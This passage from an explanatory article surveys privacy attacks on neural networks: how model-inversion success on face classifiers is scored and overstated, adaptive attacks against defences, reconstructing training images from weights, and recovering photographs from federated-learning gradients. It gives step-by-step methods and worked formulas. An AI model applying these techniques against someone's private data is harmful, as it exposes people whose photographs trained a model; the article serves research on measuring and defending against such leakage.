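Researchers usually test whether a rebuilt face shows the real person with a method from the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues that introduced face generators into these attacks. They train an evaluation model on the same private photographs as the target model, to recognise the same people. They then run each rebuilt face through the evaluation model and count a success if its top prediction is the targeted person. An attacker couldn't calculate the attack accuracy, which is the share of successes, because training the evaluation model requires the private photographs.

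The evaluation model is usually a network called Inception-v3. In *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025), it recognised 96.53% of real test photographs from FaceScrub, the collection of 530 actors, and 94.87% from CelebA, a collection from which researchers usually take 1,000 celebrities. It may be less reliable on rebuilt faces, because the attacker has adjusted them step by step to get a high confidence from a very similar network. For FaceScrub, it also has to pick one of the 530 actors, however poor the likeness. In *SoK*, Wen and colleagues used the 2015 attack to make images that look like random noise, and an evaluation model still assigned them to the intended classes with a confidence above 0.9.

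### Evidence that the scores are too high

A face generator prevents noisy results, but it can still produce a convincing picture of the wrong person. To measure how often this happens, Ho, Koh and colleagues replaced the evaluation model with Gemini 2.0, Google's general-purpose language model that also accepts images (*Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, 2025). They showed Gemini each rebuilt face next to four real photographs of the target and asked whether it was the same person, allowing for differences in age, lighting, hairstyle and glasses.

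They re-scored 27 combinations of attack, target model and dataset, four of which included a defence. The success rate of Plug & Play against a ResNet-18 trained on FaceScrub fell from 91.39% to 28.37%. All 27 new success rates were below 80%.

Ho and colleagues argue that many of the false successes are adversarial examples. The best-known kind is a photograph with changes too small to see that make a classifier misidentify the person. In these false successes, the face visibly belongs to someone else, but the classifier identifies it as the target. An image that fools one network often fools another, especially if both were trained on the same task with similar data, as the target and evaluation models were.

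To test this explanation, they gave Inception-v3 the rebuilt faces that their new judge had rejected, and it assigned 89.04% of them to the target. As a control, they took the same number of Flickr photographs of strangers and gave each one a random name from FaceScrub. Inception-v3 picked that name for only 0.94% of them. The model therefore doesn't readily classify a stranger as a given actor, and the attack must have put something into the rebuilt faces that the model responds to.

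That could still be a partial likeness. Gemini may well reject a face that has the target's jaw and hairline but the wrong eyes, while a classifier that has to choose among 530 people may well pick the target. A comparison with randomly chosen strangers can't rule this out. Photographs of people who look like the target would have been a better control.

The paper's false-positive rates, which go up to 99%, measure, among the faces that Gemini rejects, the share that the evaluation model accepts. They are easy to confuse with the share of claimed successes that Gemini rejects, which is calculated from the paper's other figures and shown in the last column here.

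| Attack | Evaluation model accepts | Gemini accepts | False-positive rate | Claimed successes that Gemini rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug & Play on FaceScrub | 91.4% | 28.4% | 90.1% | 71% |
| IF-GMI on FaceScrub, with a generator trained on art | 72.5% | 1.6% | 72.2% | 98% |
| PLGMI on CelebA | 98.7% | 73.7% | 99.5% | 26% |
| Chen and colleagues' attack on CelebA, with a generator trained on Flickr portraits | 42.5% | 38.1% | 41.3% | 60% |

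PLGMI, which trains its generator with labels from the target model, has the highest false-positive rate but the smallest share of false successes, because Gemini rejected few of its faces. In the last row, the evaluation model and Gemini accepted nearly the same number of faces, but often not the same ones. The evaluation model accepted 44% of the faces that Gemini accepted and 41% of those that Gemini rejected, so knowing whether it accepted a face hardly helps to predict whether Gemini did.

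These results depend on how well Gemini judges faces. With real photographs from FaceScrub, it recognised the same person in 93.84% of cases and wrongly accepted a different person in 4.41%. For CelebA, the figures were 94.88% and 8.25%. Rebuilt faces were harder to judge. Four people judged each of 300 rebuilt faces, and the researchers kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Gemini accepted 95.16% of the faces people had accepted, but also 22.88% of those they had rejected. Its errors on rebuilt faces therefore mostly overstate the attack's success, so they can't explain a fall from 91% to 28%.

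The size of the exaggeration is less certain. The test left out the 85 faces that split people evenly, and these are probably the partial likenesses. In a further comparison that treated human judgement as correct, the evaluation model had a false-positive rate of 43.70%, compared with 15.13% for Gemini. The evaluation model's rate was above 70% in most cases when Gemini was the reference.

Some attacks also did fairly well under the stricter test. On CelebA, Gemini accepted 66% to 80% of the faces when the attacker's generator was trained on other people's photographs from the same collection, and 36% to 55% when it was trained on Flickr portraits. An attacker whose public photographs closely resemble the private ones is therefore still a real threat.

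### Evidence that the attacks are too weak

A low score can mean that a model reveals little, or that the attack failed to find what it reveals. Researchers who test a defence usually run Plug & Play with its published settings, even when the defence changes the gradients that the attack follows. Shailen Smith, Rasmus Torp and Adam Breuer changed those settings in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, which came out in October 2026. In earlier research on adversarial examples, defences repeatedly looked strong until someone adapted the attack to them.

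Smith and his colleagues made the search steps ten times as large and replaced the Poincaré distance with one of two other losses. The first was the usual negative logarithm of the confidence. The second was a variant that uses a label of about 1.05 for the target person instead of 1. The gradient with respect to the target's raw score is then roughly the confidence minus 1.05. At a confidence of 0.99, its size is 0.06 instead of 0.01, so the search keeps moving even when the confidence is close to 1.

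The researchers ran the standard attack and both new versions on each model and kept the best result. For ResNet-152 networks trained on FaceScrub, attack accuracy rose by a factor of 1.16 to 6.59. The largest increase was for a network trained with a form of label smoothing. Even for an undefended network, accuracy rose from 82.3% to 96.9%.

These scores come from the usual evaluation model, so some of the extra successes may be false. But the rebuilt faces also moved closer to the real ones by another measure, which uses FaceNet, a separately trained face recognition network. FaceNet turns each image into a list of numbers, and researchers measure the distance between the rebuilt face's list and that of the nearest private photograph. For the undefended network, the average distance fell from 0.806 to 0.712. The new settings are not better in general, since with IF-GMI they improved the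 result against only three of 13 models.

Smith and colleagues also scored the same images with a second evaluation model, which they had trained adversarially, on photographs altered to fool it. This training pushes a network to rely on clearly visible features. For a target model trained in the same way, attack accuracy rose from 0.430 with the standard evaluation model to 0.901 with the adversarially trained one. For the undefended network, it fell from 0.823 to 0.463.

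The researchers take the first result as evidence that the usual evaluation understates leakage from models that rely on visible features. Another possible explanation is that false successes carried over from the target to the new evaluation model, because both had learned from the same photographs with alterations of the same size. FaceNet gives little support for the higher score. By its measure, the faces from the adversarially trained network were on average 0.849 from the real ones, slightly further than those from the undefended network.

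The two papers can both be right because they are about different errors. Ho and colleagues had a different judge assess the same images and found that many faces counted as successes don't look like the target. In their main experiment, Smith and his colleagues found that a better search produces more successes from the same model, as scored by the same judge. A published score can therefore be too high as a count of real likenesses and still too low as a measure of what the model could reveal. Neither group had Gemini or people judge the faces from the adapted attack, so it is unclear how many of the extra successes are real likenesses.

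### Defences against inversion

Such errors matter most when researchers compare defences, because a defence can lower the score by disrupting the search or causing errors in the evaluation model, without hiding the face.

Several defences try to reduce the information that a network keeps about its training photographs. MID adds a training penalty based on mutual information, which measures how much the network's internal representation reveals about the input photograph. BiDO penalises statistical dependence between the photograph and the internal layers but rewards dependence between those layers and the label, so the network should keep what it needs to identify the person and discard the rest. The transfer-learning defence starts with a network trained on public images and trains only the later layers on the private photographs, so that fewer weights can store private information. MIDRE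 blanks out random parts of the training photographs.

Other defences interfere with the search. RoLSS removes a shortcut connection near the end of the network, which weakens the gradients that reach the image. Trap-MID trains the network to pick patient 212, for example, whenever an image contains a certain hidden pattern. A search for high confidence then tends to find the pattern instead of the face.

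Smith and colleagues tested all of these on ResNet-152 networks trained on FaceScrub.

| Defence | Accuracy on new photographs | Attack accuracy, standard attack | Attack accuracy, best of three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3% | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| MID | 95.0% | 39.1% | 59.0% |
| BiDO | 92.0% | 75.4% | 87.6% |
| Transfer learning | 89.1% | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| MIDRE | 94.1% | 45.6% | 70.4% |
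| RoLSS | 88.6% | 47.4% | 63.1% |
| Trap-MID | 92.6% | 40.1% | 87.3% |

Adapting the attack raised its accuracy most against Trap-MID, by 47 points. The adapted attack was more accurate against this defence than the standard attack was against an undefended network, although Trap-MID had seemed to halve attack accuracy. The rebuilt faces were also closer to the real ones, with the FaceNet distance falling from 0.980 to 0.777. Trap-MID kept more of its effect on CelebA, where attack accuracy was 30.2%, compared with 69.5% for an undefended network.

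Transfer learning was the strongest defence in the table, though it lowered accuracy on new photographs by about five points. But tests by Ho and colleagues on a ResNet-101 network, using the standard attack, give a reason to doubt how much it hides. Transfer learning cut the attack's success rate from 84.69% to 34.17% by the usual measure, but only from 28.68% to 25.09% when Gemini judged the matches. Most of the apparent protection probably came from a drop in false successes, which are images the evaluation model wrongly matches to the target. With RoLSS, the attack's success rate was higher than with transfer learning by the usual measure, at 43.47%, but lower by Gemini's, at 19.46%.

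*Confidently Wrong* describes another way a defence can mislead the search. BiDO and MIDRE make a network overconfident about strangers, people who were not in its training data. Its average confidence in its top prediction for a stranger's face was 0.42 without a defence, 0.60 with BiDO and 0.88 with MIDRE. The attack starts from generated faces of strangers, so it soon reaches high confidence. The gradient then shrinks, and the search stalls far from the target.

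An attacker who has the weights can undo some of this by dividing all the raw scores by a constant, called the temperature, before the softmax. This lowers the confidences without changing the network's top prediction. In a test on overconfident defended models, raising the temperature from 4 to 35 increased attack accuracy from 29% to 84%.

Overconfidence also harms the model's owner. A login kiosk normally turns away people who aren't patients because the model's confidence is low. With the threshold set to admit 95% of known people, the undefended network let in 19% of strangers, compared with 23% for BiDO and 28% for MIDRE.

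### The trade-off with robustness

These defences, if they do reduce leakage, may not work for the reason their designers gave. In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer tested the idea that a network leaks because it retains too much information about its training photographs. They strengthened BiDO's penalty until the measured dependence between the photographs and the first internal layer fell from about 74 to 2, but attack accuracy rose from 78.0% to 81.5%. When they deleted 97.8% of the pixels in each photograph before training, attack accuracy was still 59.2%, compared with 63.4% for a similarly accurate network trained on complete photographs.

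In a third experiment they shuffled the labels, so that the network could only memorise them. It learned 99.6% of the labels, but the attack failed. This is weaker evidence, because each shuffled class contains a mixture of people and so has no typical face to recover.

Torp and colleagues propose that the kind of feature a network uses matters more than the amount of information. Some features are visible, such as the shape of a nose. Others are patterns too faint for people to notice. These still help to classify new photographs, but tiny changes to the pixels can destroy them. On this theory, a network that relies on faint patterns is more private, because it gives an attacker little to build a recognisable face from, but less robust, because adversarial examples fool it easily.

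They measured robustness as the share of test photographs that a network still classified correctly after four attacks had tried to fool it, with a limit on how far any pixel could change. For 18 networks, either undefended or trained with MID, BiDO or transfer learning, they predicted attack accuracy from ordinary test accuracy and from robustness at three such limits. The fit was very close, with a pseudo-R² of 0.95 (1 is perfect) and an average error of about four percentage points. Ordinary test accuracy added almost nothing to the prediction.

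The size of the trade-off is much less certain than the fit. Each one-point drop in attack accuracy went with a loss of 0.31, 5.4 or 0.91 points of robustness, depending on the limit, and the 95% confidence interval for the 5.4 figure runs from 2.9 to 58.3. All three limits are smaller than one step between the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image file. At a limit of eight steps, which is a more usual test, even the undefended networks got every photograph wrong. The robustness that these defences give up may therefore have little practical value.

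The original analysis excluded defences that interfere with the search, such as Trap-MID and RoLSS. When Smith and colleagues applied its formula to 32 networks trained in other ways, the fit dropped to 0.32. They then fitted a new formula to 16 networks of the original types and tested it on the same 32. The fit was 0.60 with the standard attack and evaluation model, and 0.74 with the adapted attacks and the adversarially trained evaluation model, with a typical error of about 16 percentage points. They conclude that the trade-off applies broadly and that weak attacks had hidden it. But about two-thirds of the improvement came from refitting the formula rather than from changing the attack or the evaluation model. With the other measures held constant, robustness at the smallest limit was also associated with more leakage in the original formula but less in the new ones. The general pattern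 has some support, but the formula is too unstable to quantify the trade-off for a particular defence.

An experiment gives stronger evidence that the type of feature matters. Torp and colleagues altered each training photograph faintly until the network classified it as a different, randomly chosen person, then trained the network to give that wrong answer alongside its normal training. This rewards the network for using faint patterns. They trained ten networks and randomly chose five to receive this treatment. Attack accuracy was 6.5% on those five and 84% on the rest. In the later study, the adapted attacks did no better than the standard one against such a network on FaceScrub.

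So training a network to use faint patterns can make inversion fail, but this doesn't mean that every successful defence has to work that way. *Confidently Wrong* reports that mixup, which trains on blends of two photographs, lost much less robustness for each point it took off the attack's accuracy. At the middle limit, the loss was 0.12 to 0.28 points, compared with 1.30 to 1.78 for training on faint patterns. Those figures come from Plug & Play with its original settings, and the loss per point would be higher if an adapted attack recovered more of the faces.

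## Can training examples be computed from a network's weights?

The attacks on face classifiers recover a person's general appearance rather than a particular photograph. An attacker who has a network's weights can sometimes recover the training images themselves. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, Haim, Vardi and colleagues (2022) recovered dozens of training images from the weights of a small classifier, without using similar pictures to guide the search. Their method sets up an equation in which the weights are known and the training images are the unknowns.

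### The margin equation

Each training step adds a multiple of every example's gradient to the weights. But the gradients change as the weights change, and an attacker sees only the final weights. Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li, and later Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky, proved a result that avoids this problem for some networks.

Suppose a network has a single output f(θ; x), where θ is the list of weights and x is an image. A positive output means "animal" and a negative one means "vehicle". If the label y is +1 for animals and −1 for vehicles, y f(θ; x) is positive whenever the network is right. The smallest value of this product over the training data is the margin. Doubling all the weights increases the margin without changing any answer, so only the proportions between the weights matter. If training continues long after the network has learned every example, these proportions approach a solution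 to a particular problem, which is to find the smallest weights for which y f(θ; x) is at least 1 on every example. (The theorem guarantees only a stationary point, which may not be the best solution.) At such a point,

θ = Σ λ_i y_i ∇f(θ; x_i)

Here x_i and y_i are the i-th training image and its label, and ∇f(θ; x_i) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. λ_i is zero or positive and sets how much the example contributes to the weights. It is zero for every example that isn't on the margin, so the weights depend only on the examples that the network classifies with the least confidence.

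The theorem assumes infinitely small training steps and unlimited training time. It covers networks of ReLU neurons, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The networks can't have shortcut connections, and only the first layer can have constant terms.

The attacker knows θ and can compute ∇f for any image. The attack starts from random images, at least twice as many as the attacker thinks there were, and labels half of them +1 and half −1. It then adjusts the images and the λ_i to minimise

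‖θ − Σ λ_i y_i ∇f(θ; x_i)‖²

plus penalties for negative λ_i and impossible pixel values. Surplus images do no harm, because the search can set their λ_i to zero.

Computing training examples from a network's weights might work because the weights can supply more equations than there are unknowns. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, so 500 pictures have about 1.5 million unknown values. A network with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons has about 4.1 million weights, and each weight supplies one equation.

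### What the attack recovered

Haim and colleagues trained networks of this size on 50 to 1,000 pictures. Some learned to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, and others learned to tell odd from even digits in MNIST, a collection of handwritten numerals. With 500 training pictures, the best reconstructions were slightly noisy copies of pictures from the training set. The networks also generalized, correctly classifying 78% of new CIFAR-10 pictures and 88% of new digits.

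Ordinary model inversion on the same networks produced only blurry class images. In a test with 20 training points on a circle, inversion found 7 and the new attack found all 20.

Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues, in *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023), counted how many training pictures were reconstructed well from a similar network. They called a reconstruction good if it scored at least 0.4 against a training picture on SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical images. They chose this threshold by eye. Of 500 training pictures, 40 had a good reconstruction.

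The training conditions favoured the attacker. Haim and colleagues trained for a million passes through the data and started the first layer's weights very close to zero. Recovery was worse when training was shorter or used more pictures. According to Buzaglo and colleagues, no pictures were recovered from networks with ordinary starting weights.

The researchers also ran each attack 100 times with different settings, which produced 100,000 candidate images for a network trained on 500 pictures. They found the good ones by comparing them with the real training data, which an attacker wouldn't have. Wen and colleagues argue in *SoK* that the selection must not use any information about the target data. They tested the attack on a deeper network trained on 1,000 to 20,000 celebrity photographs, and the average SSIM between a reconstruction and the nearest training photograph stayed below 0.05.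 This average includes the failures, so it isn't comparable with a count of the best matches, but it gives an attacker little reason to expect success.

### Different data, same weights

Having more equations than unknowns doesn't guarantee a unique answer. The simplest counterexample is a linear classifier with two weights, f(w; x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its gradient with respect to the weights is x itself, so the margin equation becomes w = Σ λ_i y_i x_i. All three of these training sets lead to the weights w = (1, 0):

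| Training set | Examples labelled +1 | Examples labelled −1 | Values of λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | ½, ½ |
| B | (1, 5) | (−1, 5) | ½, ½ |
| C | (1, 3) and (1, −3) | (−1, 0) | ¼, ¼, ½ |

For set A, the sum is ½(1, 1) − ½(−1, 1) = (1, 0). For set B, it is ½(1, 5) − ½(−1, 5), which is also (1, 0). In both sets, every example is on the margin, and no smaller weights would satisfy the margin constraints. An attacker who has these weights can't tell whether the second coordinate was 1 or 5, or even how many examples there were.

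Adding weights doesn't make the training examples recoverable if the network stays linear. *Data Reconstruction* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can recover only the total Σ λ_i y_i x_i from a two-layer linear network of any width. Even if the weights give millions of equations, they all repeat the same information.

Nonlinear neurons can separate the examples. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, a neuron's incoming weights at a solution of the margin equation equal v Σ λ_i y_i x_i, where v is the neuron's outgoing weight and the sum covers only the examples that activate the neuron. If two neurons are activated by the same examples except for one photograph, dividing each neuron's incoming weights by its v and subtracting one result from the other leaves that photograph, multiplied by an unknown number.

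Shen and colleagues worked out when this kind of separation is complete for neurons that raise their input to a power. With squares, the weights reveal only a matrix of second moments, Σ λ_i y_i x_i x_iᵀ, which many different datasets share. With cubes or higher powers, the weights almost always determine every example on the margin if the examples are linearly independent and all have length 1, and the network has enough neurons. For cubes and inputs of d numbers, that means at least d(d + 1)/2 neurons, or about 4.7 million for a CIFAR-10 picture. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The theorem doesn't cover ReLU neurons, so whether the attack on ordinary networks has a unique answer remains open.

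### More classes and other losses

Buzaglo and colleagues extended the attack to more than two classes by replacing f with the correct class's raw score minus the highest score among the other classes. When they trained on 500 pictures in ten classes instead of two, the number of good reconstructions rose from 40 to 101. They attribute this to the larger number of examples on the margin. A login classifier with 500 patients might be more exposed than a two-class model trained on the same number of photographs, although they tested no more than ten classes.

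They also found a way to avoid the margin theorem. Many developers use weight decay, which adds (μ/2)‖θ‖² to the total loss to keep the weights small. When training has converged, the gradient of this total is zero, so

θ = Σ c_i ∇f(θ; x_i), with c_i = −(1/μ) × ∂L_i/∂f

where L_i is the loss on example i. This has the same form as the margin equation but holds for any smooth loss, including those for predicting a number instead of a class. It also removes the need for tiny starting weights. With some strengths of weight decay, the researchers recovered more pictures than from networks that had started near zero. They also recovered pictures from a small convolutional network, a type designed for images, on which the original attack had failed. Training pictures with a high loss were easier to recover, which fits the formula, since c_i is large when the loss still changes steeply with the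 output.

The size of the training set remained the main obstacle. With ten training pictures, the attack could recover all of them from a fairly narrow network. With 500 pictures and two classes, it never recovered more than 8%. It recovered some pictures from a network trained on 5,000, but that network had 10,000 neurons in each hidden layer. None of the networks had shortcut connections, and none was trained on randomly altered copies of the pictures, which is standard practice in image recognition.

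### Replaying the training

The margin equation uses only the gradients at the final weights, so it works best when each example's gradient keeps roughly the same direction throughout training. *Simulating Training Dynamics to Reconstruct Training Data from Deep Neural Networks* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how consistent that direction is, on a scale where 1 means it never changes. A simple network 1,000 neurons wide scored 0.93, while ResNet-18, a deep network with shortcut connections, scored 0.60.

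Their method, SimuDy, replays the whole training process. The attacker needs the weights from both before and after training:

1. Start with random images and give them labels.
2. Train a copy of the network on these images from the original starting weights.
3. Compare the direction of the resulting change in the weights with that of the real change.
4. Work out how changing each pixel would bring the two directions closer, and adjust the images.
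5. Repeat until the match stops improving.

The method also favours smooth images, in which neighbouring pixels have similar values. An attacker may well know the starting weights if the model's owner fine-tuned a public model (trained it further on private data). Tian and colleagues tested this case with ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. The attacker doesn't need to know the exact training settings, because trying several values and keeping the one with the best match works nearly as well. The attacker can also guess the number of pictures, as long as the guess is too high rather than too low. With 60 candidates for 40 real pictures, the attack recovered the 40 and turned the rest into images that barely affected the weights. With only 20 candidates, it blended several pictures into one.

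| Training pictures | Average SSIM, SimuDy | Average SSIM, margin equation | Memory for SimuDy | Time for SimuDy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 4 GB | 1 hour |
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 11 GB | 6 hours |
| 80 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 16 GB | 13 hours |
| 120 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 22 GB | 15 hours |

Tian and colleagues judged by eye that SimuDy recovered nearly all the pictures in the sets of 20 and 50, and about 80 of the 120. Even in the smallest set, the average picture would not meet the 0.4 threshold for a good reconstruction. SimuDy still does far better than the margin equation on ResNet-18, but it has to keep the entire replay in memory, and 120 small pictures almost filled the graphics card's memory.

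The recovered backgrounds were also less reliable than the main objects. When the researchers started from ordinary photographs instead of random noise, the background of the result still resembled the starting photograph. They suggest that backgrounds have little effect on how the weights change. In the photograph of patient 212, the attack might therefore recover the face accurately but not the wall clock.

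SimuDy also recovered ten larger photographs from a vision transformer, another common type of image model. It recovered short training sentences from TinyBERT, a small language model, some word for word and others with the words in the wrong order.

### A guarantee for wide networks

Noel Loo and colleagues proved that an attacker who knows the starting weights of an infinitely wide network can recover its entire training set. Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees*, later proved a version for finite-width networks whose first layer is random and fixed, so that training changes only the output weights. If such a network is wide enough, then with high probability the attack produces, for every training example, an image that differs from it by no more than the two most similar examples differ from each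 other.

The proof assumes that every example has the same known length and contributes at least a minimum amount to the weights. Training and the attacker's search must both reach the exact optimum, and the neurons can't be ReLUs. The required network width grows at least as fast as the fourth power of the number of examples, so the theorem gives no guarantee for networks of ordinary size.

Tansley and colleagues tested ordinary ReLU networks trained on 10 or 100 CIFAR-10 pictures and found that reconstruction errors shrank as the networks became wider. They also found that, without weight decay, training changes each first-layer neuron's incoming weights by a weighted sum of the training pictures. An attacker can use these changes to narrow the search for each picture. With 100 training pictures, this means searching over 100 numbers per picture instead of 3,072. On artificial data, narrowing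 the search this way roughly halved the network width needed for recovery.

### Solutions that were never in the data

Without the starting weights, an attacker has less information. *No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) argues that the margin equation alone can't identify the training data. It gives two ways to turn a true solution into a false one that still satisfies the equation. One is to replace two pictures that have the same label and activate exactly the same neurons with a blend of the two. The other is to split a picture into two altered copies, each with half the original's λ. One copy adds some pattern to the picture and the other subtracts it, and both must activate the same neurons as the original.

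For two-layer networks, Refael and colleagues proved that false solutions exist at any distance from the real data whenever the training examples don't span the space of possible inputs. Pictures can't span that space when there are fewer of them than pixel values in each one, as with 500 pictures of 3,072 values each. But very distant solutions contain impossible pixel values, which Haim and colleagues had penalised. Refael and colleagues deliberately left out such prior knowledge, so their theorem is compatible with the earlier successes. It suggests that those successes depended partly on knowing the range of the pixel values.

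Their experiments support this reading. They trained a network on 500 random points at distance 1 from the origin and started the search at various distances. All the runs satisfied the equation about equally well, but the recovered points were further from the real ones when the search started at the wrong distance. In another test, they added a constant to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 training pictures without telling the attacker. With a constant of 0.5, the reconstructions showed only vague features of a few pictures, and with a constant of 5 the attack failed completely. Many reconstructions looked like averages of several training pictures, as expected from the blending argument.

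Refael and colleagues propose a secret shift of this kind as a defence, but acknowledge that an attacker might work out the range of the data from the model. The shortcut that Tansley and colleagues found makes this a serious concern. If an attacker can learn from the first layer which combinations of pixels make up the pictures, they could reject many of the distant false solutions, because those solutions add patterns that no training picture contains.

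The two groups also disagree about how longer training affects vulnerability. Haim and colleagues recovered better images from networks they had trained for longer, whereas Refael and colleagues conclude that well-trained networks are less vulnerable. Their theorems show that false solutions can lie further from the data as training approaches its limit, but not that a search starting in the right range will end at one. The experiments are therefore the better guide to what an attacker who knows the range could recover.

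Even an attacker who reconstructs a convincing picture may not know whether it came from the training set. *Training Data Reconstruction: Privacy due to Uncertainty?* (Runkel and colleagues, 2024), cited by Refael and colleagues, found that the starting point strongly affects the result and that an attack can produce plausible images that were never in the training set. This uncertainty also matters for newer attacks such as the one in *TLDR* (Suhail, Gupta and Sethi, 2026), which reports recovering "training-like" data from the weights of several types of network trained on larger datasets. *TLDR* measures success by similarity to real training pictures, which doesn't prove that the attack recovered a particular one.

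*ImpMIA* (2025) uses the margin equation for tracing. It keeps the candidate pictures fixed and solves only for the λ_i, which is much easier than solving for the pictures too, because the equation is linear in the λ_i. A candidate with a large λ_i is probably a training example. But this test can't reliably expose a false reconstruction, because the attacker has already adjusted the reconstructed pictures to satisfy the same equation.

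### An attacker who knows every other record

*Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) gives the attacker far more information: the weights, the training algorithm and every training record except one. The attacker then tries to recover the missing record.

For simple models such as logistic regression, an attacker who knows every other record can calculate the missing one exactly. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of a record's attributes x, plus a constant, into a probability p, and each label y is 0 or 1. When training is complete, the sums of (p − y) and (p − y)x over all records are both zero. Suppose each record has two attributes, and the known records contribute 0.3 to the first sum and (0.6, −0.9) to the second. The missing record must then contribute −0.3 and (−0.6, 0.9). Dividing the second contribution by the first gives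 x = (2, −3), and y must be 1 because p − y is negative. Knowing the other records removes the ambiguity between sets A, B and C.

Neural networks have no formula for computing a missing training record from the weights, so Balle and colleagues trained a second network to do it. The attacker trains many models, each on the known records plus a different substitute for the missing one, and the second network learns to reconstruct the substitute from a model's weights. The attacker then gives it the real model's weights. Applied to MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers, this method produced close likenesses of the missing pictures. The substitutes didn't have to come from the same source as the training data. Knowing the starting weights helped a great deal, but the attacker didn't need to know the order in which the records were used in training.

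Balle and colleagues call this attacker unrealistic. They chose it because a defence that works against someone who knows almost everything also works against anyone who knows less, and because differential privacy, which formally limits reconstruction, assumes the same kind of attacker. Their worst-case result shows that weights can contain enough information to reveal a single record. The false solutions that Refael and colleagues found don't contradict this, because an attacker with all the other records can rule out most of those solutions.

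Refael and colleagues disagree with Haim and colleagues about whether, in practice, someone who has little more than the weights can recover training pictures and recognise the real ones. None of these experiments shows that this is possible for a model trained on a clinic's 10,000 photographs. The risk is more realistic for a clinic that fine-tunes a public model on a few dozen photographs and publishes the result, because an attacker can download the starting weights and replay the training.

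## What leaks when model updates are shared?

Recovering a photograph from a finished model is hard partly because the weights combine the effects of every example across all training steps. Recovery is much easier for an attacker who can see the update from a single step, and organisations that train a model together may send each other these updates.

### Federated learning

Several clinics might want to train the classifier that recognises a genetic disorder from a face together, without sharing their patients' photographs. In federated learning, a central server sends the current weights to each clinic, or client. The client calculates how to change the weights to fit its own photographs and returns only this update. The server averages the updates, applies the result to the model and starts another round. *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2024)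 gives Google's phone keyboard, healthcare and finance as applications.

In the simplest method, FedSGD, a client returns the gradient of its loss on one batch of examples. In FedAvg, the client trains for several steps on its own data and returns the new weights, so the server receives only the total change over those steps.

The attacker is usually whoever runs the server. They know the weights that produced the gradient, and the gradient otherwise depends almost entirely on the client's batch. If the model has 4 million weights, the gradient gives the attacker 4 million equations about perhaps eight photographs, while the margin equation gives only as many equations about the entire training set.

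### Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient

Sometimes the attacker can solve the equations with a single division. Take a neuron that receives every pixel of the input x. It computes z = w·x + b, where w is its list of weights and b is a constant called the bias. If c is the rate at which the loss rises with z, the chain rule gives

gradient for w = c x, gradient for b = c

The attacker doesn't know c, but it cancels when they divide the weight gradients by the bias gradient. For example, if the input has three pixels, the bias gradient is 0.2 and the weight gradients are (0.1, 0.04, 0.16), dividing each weight gradient by 0.2 gives the input, (0.5, 0.2, 0.8).

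A batch of two photographs breaks this method, because the client sends only the average of their gradients.

| | Bias gradient | Weight gradients | Result of the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| First photograph | 0.2 | (0.1, 0.04, 0.16) | (0.5, 0.2, 0.8) |
| Second photograph | 0.3 | (0.27, 0.18, 0.03) | (0.9, 0.6, 0.1) |
| Average sent to the server | 0.25 | (0.185, 0.11, 0.095) | (0.74, 0.44, 0.38) |

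The last result is 40% of the first photograph plus 60% of the second, and countless other pairs would give the same mixture. If the two values of c have opposite signs, one share is negative and the mixture may contain impossible pixel values. But the shares always add up to 1, and *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (Bouros and Liavas, 2026) uses this fact to narrow the search for the original inputs.

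### Recovering a batch one example at a time

ReLU neurons offer a way around the averaging. An example that gives a neuron a negative z contributes nothing to that neuron's gradient, so if only one example in the batch activates the neuron, the division still recovers it exactly. Earlier attacks stopped once they had found these isolated examples. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, continue from there:

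1. Do the division for every neuron.
2. Run each result through the network with every possible label, and compute the bias gradients it would have produced. A real example matches the observed gradients for one label, while a mixture matches for none.
3. Subtract the gradients of the confirmed examples from the total.
4. Repeat, because some neurons that several examples had activated now have only one left.

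They tested this on a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons, without altering the model. The table shows the share of each batch that the attack recovered exactly, for three image datasets and one of smartphone motion measurements.

| Data | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (photographs) | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures) | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
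| HARUS (smartphone motion) | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

SPEAR++, an earlier attack on unaltered models, recovered batches of at most about 65 from a network of the same width. Unusual examples are the most exposed, since they activate neurons that few others do. In one batch of 256, the attack recovered 61 pictures, mostly atypical ones, before it stalled. A patient whose photograph looks unlike the others may therefore be at much greater risk than average.

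The copies are exact, so they would include the wall clock behind patient 212. But the attack requires a first layer in which every neuron receives the whole input, whereas most image networks begin with convolutions, which process small patches. The network also had random starting weights, and each client took only one training step.

### Gradient matching

Gradient matching works on more kinds of network but gives less certain results. Ligeng Zhu and colleagues introduced it in 2019. Their attacker starts with a random image x′ and a random label y′, computes the gradient they would produce, and adjusts both to minimise

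‖∇L(f(x′; θ), y′) − g‖²

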